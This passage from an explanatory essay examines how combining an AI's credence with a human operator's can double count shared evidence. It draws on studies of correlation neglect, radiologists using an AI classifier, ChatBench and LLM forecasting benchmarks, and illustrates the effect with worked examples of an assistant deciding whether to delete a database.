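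Expertise probably affects these rates. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) compare a senior doctor who is right 95% of the time with a novice who is right 80% of the time. They expect the senior to remain almost independent after reading the novice's report, but the novice may set aside much of their own evidence after reading the senior's. An operator who knows less than the AI about the question is more like the novice.

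Whoever combines the two opinions may recognise the dependence and still not allow for it. Strittmatter and colleagues' 80 participants could tell that a doctor who had read a colleague's report depended on it, but their probability estimates showed no overall effect of that dependence. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 people about a warehouse fire. Most preferred to consult an investigator who had not seen the first report, yet they changed their minds by about the same amount whether or not the investigator they heard from had seen it.

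Agreement between dependent sources can be worth more than agreement between independent ones. Barnett describes two contrarians who are each right five times in six but disagree as often as that accuracy allows, so they are never wrong about the same question and must be right whenever they agree. Barnett grants that such a pair is unrealistic, but considers it more realistic for two people to have complementary skills and almost never make mistakes in the same area. Their agreement might not be conclusive, but it would still be worth more than that of independent sources. An operator who is less accurate than the AI overall could still be an excellent check on it if they rarely miss the mistakes it makes.

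### What subtraction leaves out

The subtraction formula can give the right answer when an operator checks the plan and reports an updated credence. If they start from the AI's 90%, add the evidence from their own check and report 93%, then β is 1 and the pooled credence is 93%. But operators often just approve a plan, or repeat the AI's figure to show they don't object. With a report of 90% and a β of 1, the formula returns 90% whether the operator spent an hour on the logs or approved the plan unread. The hour of checking might justify raising the pooled credence to 93%, but the two credences don't show whether it took place.

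The company also can't find the value of the check by asking what the operator would have thought without the report. For example, the AI might report that the connection log has no entries since April, and the operator might then remember that someone wiped the log in March and switched off recording in May. The operator's objection is new evidence, even though they thought of it only because they read the report.

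A single value of β causes a different problem when the operator checks only some claims. Barnett argues that dependence belongs to particular opinions rather than to people. In his example, a student copies a neighbour's answer when the neighbour is 90% confident, which is the neighbour's maximum, and otherwise works through the problem alone and reports 80% confidence. An operator who accepts the AI's most confident claims without checking them and examines the rest would behave in the same way.

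A developer who looked at all the past cases together might choose a β of one half for this operator. The table assumes even prior odds and that the operator has separate evidence whenever they work alone.

| AI's credence | What the operator does | Operator's credence | Correct pool | Pool with β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Copies the AI | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 80% | Works alone | 80% | 94% | 89% |

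The averaged correction overestimates the probability when the AI is confident and underestimates it when the AI is not. Using it with a threshold of 95.2% would allow a deletion based on the AI's evidence alone. A developer could avoid this by recording how often the operator endorses true and false claims at each level of the AI's confidence, and using those rates in place of β.

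## Experiments on people who combine AI predictions with their own evidence

How much a pool double counts depends partly on how operators have already used the AI's output. They may give it too much or too little weight, and they may not notice that it rests on evidence they already have. Even when no AI is involved, people are prone to correlation neglect, which means treating dependent sources as independent.

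### Correlation neglect in the laboratory

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. Another 47 saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, which gave the average of A's and B's estimates, of A's and C's, and of A's and D's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone in the second group could double a report and subtract A's estimate to recover the other computer's estimate.

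In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those numbers gives 9.88, because A's estimate counts for five eighths of the result and each of the others for one eighth. The true number was 10, so in this task the mistake made the average more accurate. Over many tasks the mistake does not bias estimates up or down, but it makes their error variance 75% larger than it needs to be.

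Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer 0 if the person had fully undone the averaging and 1 if they had taken the reports at face value. The median score was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. The first group earned 12.92 euros on average and the second 10.25. Tripling the payments made almost no difference, and people did not improve over the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann also divided people into three types. About 14% corrected almost completely for the averaging, 69% corrected very little, and the rest gave erratic answers.

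The people in the second group knew how the reports were produced. Enke and Zimmermann let them start only after they had answered control questions, such as what an intermediary would report if A's estimate was 6 and B's was 12. Most people could also do the arithmetic. In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero, and in the more complex version, drawing people's attention to the correlation had a large effect on their answers. People therefore usually went wrong because they didn't think of the overlap, which is easy to miss when an AI's report doesn't list its sources.

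In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) found the same neglect with more familiar material. People read two newspaper articles reporting forecasts of German economic growth by different research institutes, then estimated the growth rate themselves. Many did not allow for the correlation between the two forecasts, although it was easy to see.

People can do better when the overlap is very obvious. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) told 241 people about tennis teams of two randomly paired colleagues. Two scouts forecast each team's chances. Either each scout had watched a different player, or both had watched both players. When the scouts agreed, people correctly gave more extreme estimates if the scouts had watched different players. But operators seldom know so exactly which evidence an AI has used.

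### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists who judged how likely patients were to have various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experimenters separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI was an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input was the patient's X-ray, so the radiologists already had much of the evidence behind its predictions.

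Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by that standard, and the best combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure and to mislead those who had been confident that the condition was absent. A Bayesian with correct beliefs could not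 do worse on average after seeing the AI's prediction, since they could always disregard it.

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers of 68 of them who had judged the same patients both with and without the AI. About half of these had at least two weeks between one reading of a case and the next, so that they would not remember it. The others judged each case first without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

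log-odds with the AI = b × (AI's weight of evidence) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

The likelihood ratio behind the AI's weight of evidence is how much more often the AI gives this prediction when the patient has the condition than when they don't. The correct calculation accounts for what the radiologist has already seen by using only X-rays that look like this one to the radiologist. Someone who neglects the dependence between the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own evidence uses all X-rays. A Bayesian uses the correct ratio and sets both b and d to 1.

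The version that fitted best used the second likelihood ratio, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists behaved as though the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves (a β of about one quarter, in the terms used earlier). Two versions in which the radiologists allowed for the dependence fitted much worse. The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which rules out an explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of liability had made radiologists willing to raise their probabilities but not to lower them.

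### Why only one of the two errors can do harm

Suppose a radiologist judges the AI's evidence correctly but gives it too little weight. Their credence then moves in the right direction and stops short of where it should be. If this takes them across the threshold for recommending treatment, the full move would have crossed it as well. Every decision they change is one that a Bayesian would also have changed, so at worst they miss some of the benefit. (This assumes that they give their own evidence its full weight, which is close to the estimate of 0.88.)

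People who neglect the dependence can update in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this is mild evidence for the condition because it is above the base rate. But the radiologist has already seen a shadow on the same X-ray and put the probability at 60%. If the AI usually gives about 50% when such a shadow is a sign of disease, then 30% is low for this image, and the radiologist should become less confident. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent goes up to 72%. With b at 0.26, they go up only to 63%, so underweighting the AI reduces the error, but they still update in the wrong direction.

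Agarwal and colleagues tested this by sorting judgments according to how someone who gave the AI full weight but neglected the dependence would have revised their probability. The error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1. It averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

| Move by someone who neglects dependence | Share of judgments | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian |
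|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

With these shares, the gains in the first row and the losses in the other two almost cancel, which is why the AI appeared to make no difference on average. The fitted equation gets the direction of all three changes right but understates their size. For example, it predicts a rise of only 0.001 in the middle row. Neglect of dependence is probably not the whole explanation, but no version without it produced the losses at all.

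Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For one of the conditions, if missing a diagnosis is harmful enough, a radiologist should be involved in 51% of cases and the AI should decide the others alone. Radiologists should not see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they handle. If they combined the prediction with their own evidence correctly, it would be best for them to see it in most of the cases they handle.

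### When assistance helps and when it harms

Two mathematical models describe when people who neglect overlap are better off without the AI. In the first, Amin and colleagues consider someone who estimates a quantity, such as the number of hours it will take to restore a database. Precision here means 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H the human's, τ_A the AI's and λ the overlap. The person knows all three precisions but treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own. Their expected squared error is then

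1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error they would have if the evidence really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Comparing this with the error of the person alone, 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and of the AI alone, 1/(τ₀ + τ_A), gives the following thresholds:

- If λ is below 1/2, seeing the AI's estimate always helps.
- If λ is above 1/2, it helps only when τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).
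- The AI alone does better than the person with the AI when τ_A exceeds [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ.
- If λ is above 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), the person with the AI is never the best of the three.

In this example, the prior and the operator each have a precision of 1, and the overlap is 0.67. The AI's estimate helps the operator once its precision passes 0.68, and the AI does better alone once it passes 1.10. The table gives the expected squared error for a weak, a middling and a strong AI.

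| AI's precision | Operator alone | Operator with AI | AI alone | Best use of both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.427 |

In the top row, the AI has some useful evidence, as the last column shows, but seeing it makes the operator do slightly worse. In the bottom row, the AI helps the operator a lot, but the operator still does worse than the AI would alone. The last column has the lowest value in every row, so both problems come from how the operator combines the estimates.

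The second model, by Kong and colleagues, covers yes-or-no questions and lets the person give the AI less than full weight. Someone who neglects the overlap has log-odds of h + βa, where β is called the person's trust in the AI. Kong and colleagues measure performance by how often the person lands on the correct side of 50%, which depends on how large the average of h + βa is compared with its random variation.

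For a weak AI it is easy to see where harm begins. In proportion to the AI's capability, adding βa raises the square of the average by 2β and the variance by β² + 2βλ. The second is larger when λ exceeds 1 − β/2, so with more overlap than that a weak AI makes the person less accurate. A stronger AI escapes this problem once τ_A exceeds τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β, where τ_A and τ_H now stand for the two capabilities. Finally, the AI does better alone when τ_A exceeds

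τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / 4βλ

| Weight on the AI (β) | Overlap above which a weak AI does harm | Capability at which the AI does better alone, if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.285 | 0.86 | 1.27 × the human's |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.41 × the human's |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.62 × the human's |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.72 × the human's |

Giving the AI little weight protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also leads them to underuse a strong one. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always the best target for people who neglect the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. A company that persuaded its operators to rely more on the AI without teaching them to recognise shared evidence could make them less accurate.

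Both models imply that if people keep neglecting the overlap, a capable enough AI will do better without them. This would not follow if they combined the evidence correctly, because a Bayesian with both sources never does worse than the AI alone.

### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset by Chang, Anderson and Hofman in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first gave an answer and a confidence level, then saw the response of a language model (GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b) and gave a final answer. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 workers.

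With AI help, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, a very different result from the radiologists'.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.071 | 0.127 |

Workers who had GPT-4o's help would have done better to accept all its answers. With Llama, the performance of workers with AI did not differ significantly from that of the AI alone. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, compared with 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. This pattern is plausible because the worker and the model are both likely to know a textbook method for solving a mathematics problem.

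The workers gave the AI 0.285 of the weight that a Bayesian would have given it. This is close to the radiologists' 0.26, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Kong and colleagues calculated the AI's log-odds from how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Each worker saw only one response, so some of the apparent undertrust may be because workers couldn't tell how reliable the AI was on that question. People gave AI forecasts more weight than this in the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, where the AI's share of the average was more than half.

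Kong and colleagues simulated workers who were better at weighing their own answers against the AI's. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the simulation chose whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while real workers did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the real workers, which is evidence that people can sometimes check an AI's answers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers did better because they could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

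The AI systems in these experiments are old. The radiologists used a classifier from 2019, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024. Current systems are much more capable, which in Kong and colleagues' model makes it more likely that the AI would do better alone. However, operators may have learned to give better systems more weight. The estimates of 0.26 and 0.285 are therefore not suitable default values of β for an operator working with a current system.

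### How aware people are of the overlap

The radiology data fit complete neglect of dependence, whereas Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect for the ChatBench workers. Their equations fitted 141 times worse when they set the workers' awareness of the overlap to zero. But they could not tell whether the workers were slightly or fully aware of it.

The reason is that there was so little overlap to notice. Kong and colleagues identify awareness by comparing the weights that workers give to two AIs with different overlaps. A worker who neglects the overlap gives both AIs the same weight, while one who is aware of it gives less weight to the AI that overlaps more. If the workers and the AIs were equally capable, a fully aware worker who applied the same discount of 0.285 would give GPT-4o a weight of 0.27 and Llama a weight of 0.25. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the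 discount.

The radiologists and the AI looked at the same image, so they probably shared far more evidence, which makes neglect easier to detect. But Agarwal and colleagues compared complete neglect only with versions in which radiologists correctly allowed for the dependence, at least for the condition they were judging. They did not test whether radiologists noticed only part of it, such as a third. Partial awareness could therefore be compatible with both sets of results. It would also fit the laboratory data, in which a minority corrected for the overlap almost fully and most people corrected only a little.

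People's errors may also depend on how strong the correlation is. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. They show that correlation neglect alone would always lead to too much weight, but that it need not if people also overestimate the signals' precision. If operators behave the same way, a company could not measure their weights on a task with little overlap and apply them to one with a lot.

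### What happens when a pool adds the AI again

Underweighting the AI partly offsets double counting in the operator's own judgment. Suppose the assistant starts from an even prior and reaches 90% that a database is unused. The operator already knew half of this evidence and nothing else, so they would be at 75% without the assistant's report. The correct pooled credence is 90%, because the assistant has all of the operator's evidence.

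An operator who ignored the overlap and added the assistant's log-odds in full would report 96.4%. With a β of 0.26, they report only 84.2%. That is too low, but it is below the 95.2% needed for deletion when the loss from a mistake is 20 units, so it would not lead to a wrong deletion. But if the assistant then adds its own log-odds to those of the operator's report, it gets 98% and deletes the database.

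The next table shows how many times each kind of evidence counts.

| | Shared evidence | Evidence only the AI has |
|---|---|---|
| Operator before reading the report | 1 | 0 |
| Operator after reading it, β = 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| Operator after reading it, β = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pool that adds the AI to the report, β = 0.26 | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| Correct pool | 1 | 1 |

The pool counts the shared evidence more times than an operator who trusted the AI completely would. In Kong and colleagues' model, a weak AI can harm an operator with the ChatBench weight of 0.285 only if the overlap exceeds 0.86. The pool gives the AI a weight of 1 + β, or 1.285, so a weak AI can do harm once the overlap exceeds 0.36.

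That threshold also understates the problem for an assistant that acts on expected value, because it concerns only which side of 50% the answer falls on. If all the evidence is shared and the prior is even, counting the evidence twice never moves the answer across 50%, but it can raise 90% to 98.8%, which is enough to pass the 95.2% required for a deletion.

When there is little overlap, though, adding the AI's evidence again can improve accuracy. With no overlap and the ChatBench weight, the operator's report should contain all of the AI's evidence but contains only 0.285 of it. The pool contains 1.285 times the AI's evidence, which is too much but closer to the correct amount. For tasks like the moral reasoning questions, where the estimated overlap was roughly zero, a pool that double counts might still be more accurate than the operator's report. Pooling would be much riskier for radiologists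 reading the same X-ray as the AI.

The people in these experiments made the final judgment themselves, so none of the experiments tested such a pool. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might respond strategically if an AI combined their reports with its own prediction. For example, an operator who knew that the assistant would add its log-odds again might report a lower credence than they held, and the company's earlier estimate of β would then be wrong.

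## Models trained on the text their operators learned from

Even an operator who never sees the AI's output may have learned from the same text as the AI. Both may have learned that the makers of a popular accounting program stopped supporting it in 2021, so few companies still need its databases. Both may also have taken the base rate that 80% of old databases are unused from the same survey of system administrators. They may then share a mistake, because the survey could be wrong, perhaps because administrators mostly remember the databases they deleted without trouble.

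### Shared evidence and shared bias

Counting shared evidence once solves the problem if the evidence is sound, but any mistake in it still enters the pool once. For example, the survey might put the share of old databases that are unused at 80% when the true share is 60%. If the assistant and the operator both start from the survey's figure and reach 90% and 88%, counting the survey once still leaves its overestimate in the pooled probability.

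| Method | Pooled odds | Pooled credence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding log-odds, so that the survey counts twice | 66 | 98.5% |
| Counting the survey's 80% once | 16.5 | 94.3% |
| Counting the true base rate of 60% once | 6.2 | 86.1% |

If a wrong deletion loses 10 units and a correct one gains 1, the assistant should delete only if the probability that deletion is correct is above 90.9%. An assistant that avoids double counting will still delete this database. By its estimate, deletion gains 0.37 units on average, but it actually loses 0.53.

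No choice of weights can fix this. Suppose the part that the two credences share consists of sound evidence e plus a mistake c. Both reports then contain e + c, so any pool that counts e once also counts c once. Adding operators who read the same survey would not help either, because their agreement would look like confirmation of the 80%.

Records of past outcomes can reveal a shared bias, because a bias pushes the average forecast away from the average outcome. Sound evidence also misleads people sometimes, but over many cases it does so in both directions, so forecasters can share it and still be calibrated. If the bias is the same in every case, the company can subtract it from the pooled log-odds (0.98 in this example). If it affects only some cases, like the ninety-day rule that fails for seasonal databases, subtracting an average amount would also distort the credences that were right.

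### Models that look up the human forecast

A model with a search tool can also pick up its operators' opinions after training. Suppose an operator wrote in the company's ticket system last week that a database was "70% likely dead". The assistant's own evidence supports 80%, but it finds the ticket, adds the operator's log-odds to its own and reports 90.3%. If the company then adds the operator's log-odds again, it gets 95.6% instead of the correct 90.3%, which is just enough to justify a deletion when a mistake loses 20 units.

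In this case the AI reads what the operator wrote, rather than the operator reading the AI's report. The assistant's search history would record that it opened the ticket, so the company could leave the operator's 70% out of the sum. If the developers had trained the model on old tickets instead, no such record would exist.

Forecasting researchers face the same difficulty when they compare models with people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls it "piggybacking on human forecasts". The paper's example is a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could match the crowd by copying the market price. Paleka and colleagues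 propose measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast, which is also what matters for pooling.

Looking up human forecasts makes a model more accurate. When Alur and colleagues gave their forecasting system the market price, its Brier score improved from 0.116 to 0.103 without search and from 0.085 to 0.075 with search. They otherwise blocked the system from retrieving prices, which strengthens their finding that its forecasts add information to the market's. A developer who judged a model only by its own score would see retrieving the crowd's forecast as a pure gain, although it adds no information to a pool that already includes the crowd.

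Some developers already have their bots check similar questions or prediction markets. In Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best* survey for spring 2026, these bots tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the 33 features Metaculus tested. When Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters, it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them.

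### Spiro's three studies

Spiro looked for signs of common origin in three studies. In the first, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model was given a question's title and background and replied with one number. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. GPT-4o's and Claude's errors correlated at 0.82 and the other two pairs' at 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77.

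The training data may have included some of the outcomes, so Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human feedback as possible explanations, but the study could not separate their effects.

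In the second study, Spiro tested whether people's forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each of 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after January 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts also move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' forecasts were closer to the truth than chance. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

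That result does not rule out an influence. If the true effect had been 2.3%, a study of this size would have detected it only 23% of the time. The timing also made an effect unlikely, because Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025 and tested for a pull towards models that nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the community forecast is a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move.

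The third study compared the average errors of the models and the community by topic. A positive error means that the forecasts overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

| Topic | Questions before ChatGPT | Models | Community before ChatGPT | Community after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
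| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

Across the five topics, the models' errors correlated at 0.87 with the community's errors before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with those after it. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. If an operator shared such a bias, consulting the model would seem to confirm it.

The 0.87 comes from only five topics, though, and depends heavily on one of them. Without the 16 technology questions, the correlation across the other four topics is 0.55. Chance could also easily have produced the change after ChatGPT.

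### Why raw error correlations mislead

The 0.77 in the first study is weaker evidence than its hundreds of questions suggest, because every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome. Nobody's error can be above zero when the answer is yes, or below zero when it is no. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, although they use no evidence.

The effect is almost as large for forecasters who do have evidence. Suppose half of the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters each report either 70% or 30%. Each leans the right way 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and once the answer is fixed their reports are independent. The correlation of their errors follows in four steps:

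- When the answer is yes, each error is −0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, so it averages −0.42. When the answer is no, it averages +0.42.
- This swing between −0.42 and +0.42 contributes 0.42², or 0.1764, to the variance of each forecaster's errors. Both forecasters swing together, so it contributes the same amount to their covariance.
- Around those averages, each error varies with a variance of 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.0336. This part is independent, so it adds nothing to the covariance.
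- The correlation is 0.1764 / (0.1764 + 0.0336), or 0.84.

Two forecasters whose forecasts are related only through the truth can therefore have a higher error correlation than Spiro's models. The next table shows what happens if the second forecaster sometimes copies the first.

| How often the second copies the first | Correlation of all errors | Correlation among questions with the same answer | Correct pool when both say 70% |
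|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.84 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Half the time | 0.92 | 0.5 | 75.3% |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 70% |

The raw correlation is high in every row, but the correct pooled credence ranges from 70% to 84.5%. A developer should measure dependence by separating the questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no and correlating the forecasts within each group. This follows from the definition of conditional independence.

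A more general formula gives a rough benchmark for Spiro's figure. Let V be the variance of the outcomes, which is the share that resolve yes times the share that resolve no. A calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of B has average errors on yes and no questions that differ by B/V. Two such forecasters who are independent given the truth therefore have an error covariance of V × (B/V)², or B²/V. Dividing by the variance of their errors, which is B, gives a correlation of B/V. (If their Brier scores differ, B is the geometric mean of the two.)

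The three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. According to Metaculus, about 70% of questions on the site's main feed resolve no, which would make V 0.21. Independent models with these scores would then have an average error correlation of 0.83, higher than the 0.77 that Spiro found. If half of the questions had resolved yes, independent models would have an average error correlation of 0.70, and the observed 0.77 would imply a correlation of about 0.2 within each group. Neither calculation is exact, because the models were not perfectly calibrated. But the 0.77 alone is not enough to conclude that the models are close to being one forecaster.

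The comparison with people has a similar problem. By the same formula, with 70% of questions resolving no, independent human forecasters would need Brier scores of about 0.06 for their errors to have a correlation of only 0.3. Even the whole Metaculus community did worse, scoring 0.084 on these questions, so the range of 0.1 to 0.3 probably comes from a different kind of task, such as estimating quantities.

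The comparison by topic also subtracts largely the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts. If few of the 16 technology questions happened to resolve yes, both the models and the community would appear to have given technology questions probabilities that were too high. With so few questions, chance could easily shift both averages by 0.1.

The average errors in Spiro's data are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, while chance would typically account for only about 2 points over 568 questions. An operator who combined the three would still overestimate how often the answer would be yes, however carefully they adjusted for overlap.

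### Crowds of language models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also studied dependence between models, by testing which combinations forecast best. He collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 Manifold questions. Of these, 94 resolved after every model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Douven fitted a logistic regression, which gives each model its own weight, on the 160 older questions and tested it on the 94 newer ones.

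| Method | Brier score on the 94 newer questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of all 15 models | 0.343 |

The regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less like the others' (rank correlation 0.48), but the size of a model's weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy. Nine models received negative weights. Douven concludes that the combination works because the models' errors are diverse.

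The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be chance. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even the best method had barely any skill on these questions. However, Douven's measure of dependence avoids most of the problem with Spiro's because it uses squared errors, which have no sign. In the example of the two forecasters who report 70% or 30%, it would correctly give zero.

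Douven also found that memorised answers distort comparisons between models. Each model with enough questions that had resolved before its training data ended was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those than on later ones. On the initial 208 questions, the average forecast of the smaller, locally run models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the large commercial models. On the 94 newer questions, it was 8.9% worse.

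A company that fits pooling weights to old cases could make the same mistake. If the model has memorised how those cases ended, it appears to have a lot of evidence that the operators lack, and the fitted weights will favour it too much in new cases.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five newer models 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They tried all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts with at most three from one model. The best combination took two from a model that they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but excluding it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

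Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They also gathered the news for each question in advance and put it in a fixed prompt, so the models may have agreed because they had the same articles as well as similar training text. The survey of bot makers also gives reason for caution, since bots that combined several different models scored no better than those that did not. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, advise developers who combine forecasts to report both how different their models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

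When models fail together, the cause may be that some questions are harder than others. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded in a simulated market, and they were all right or all wrong far more often than independent agents would have been. But suppose each forecaster is wrong 2% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 50% of the time on the hard half. Two forecasters who share nothing will both be wrong on 12.5% of all the questions. Someone who knew only their average error rate of 26% would expect both to be wrong on 6.8%, and might attribute the difference to common training.

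In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) treat too little disagreement among advisers as evidence of dependence only after adjusting for easy questions and unequal accuracy. They calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will split, with at least two on each side, on about 61% of questions. If a panel of AIs with that accuracy nearly always agreed, their accuracy alone would not explain it.

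A researcher who wants to know whether common training makes models fail together has to remove the effect of case difficulty, but a company pooling credences should do so only if it can tell which cases are hard. If it can't, two confident answers may both come from a hard case, and the company should discount their agreement whatever the cause.

### Parity with professional forecasters

The models Spiro tested are old, and their Brier scores were about twice the Metaculus community's. AI forecasters have since almost caught up with professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Adding more bots made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed by 12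 points. Shared errors may explain that decline, but so may the weakness of the added bots.

In July 2026, ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with exceptionally accurate human forecasters, likewise reported that the best systems had probably matched the humans. However, its organisers last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and have extrapolated since. Some of its questions also come from prediction platforms, where a system with a search tool might find the crowd's forecast.

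Equal accuracy does not show whether two forecasters are independent. In each row of the table on copying, both forecasters are right 70% of the time, whether the second never copies the first or always does. Differences on individual questions are a little more informative. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in the spring 2026 tournament but finished only 1.25 points ahead overall, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were therefore not simply reproducing the professionals' forecasts, but they could still have started from the same base rates and made different errors. Detecting a shared starting point requires both sets of forecasts for the same questions, which *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) has for 181 questions from ForecastBench.

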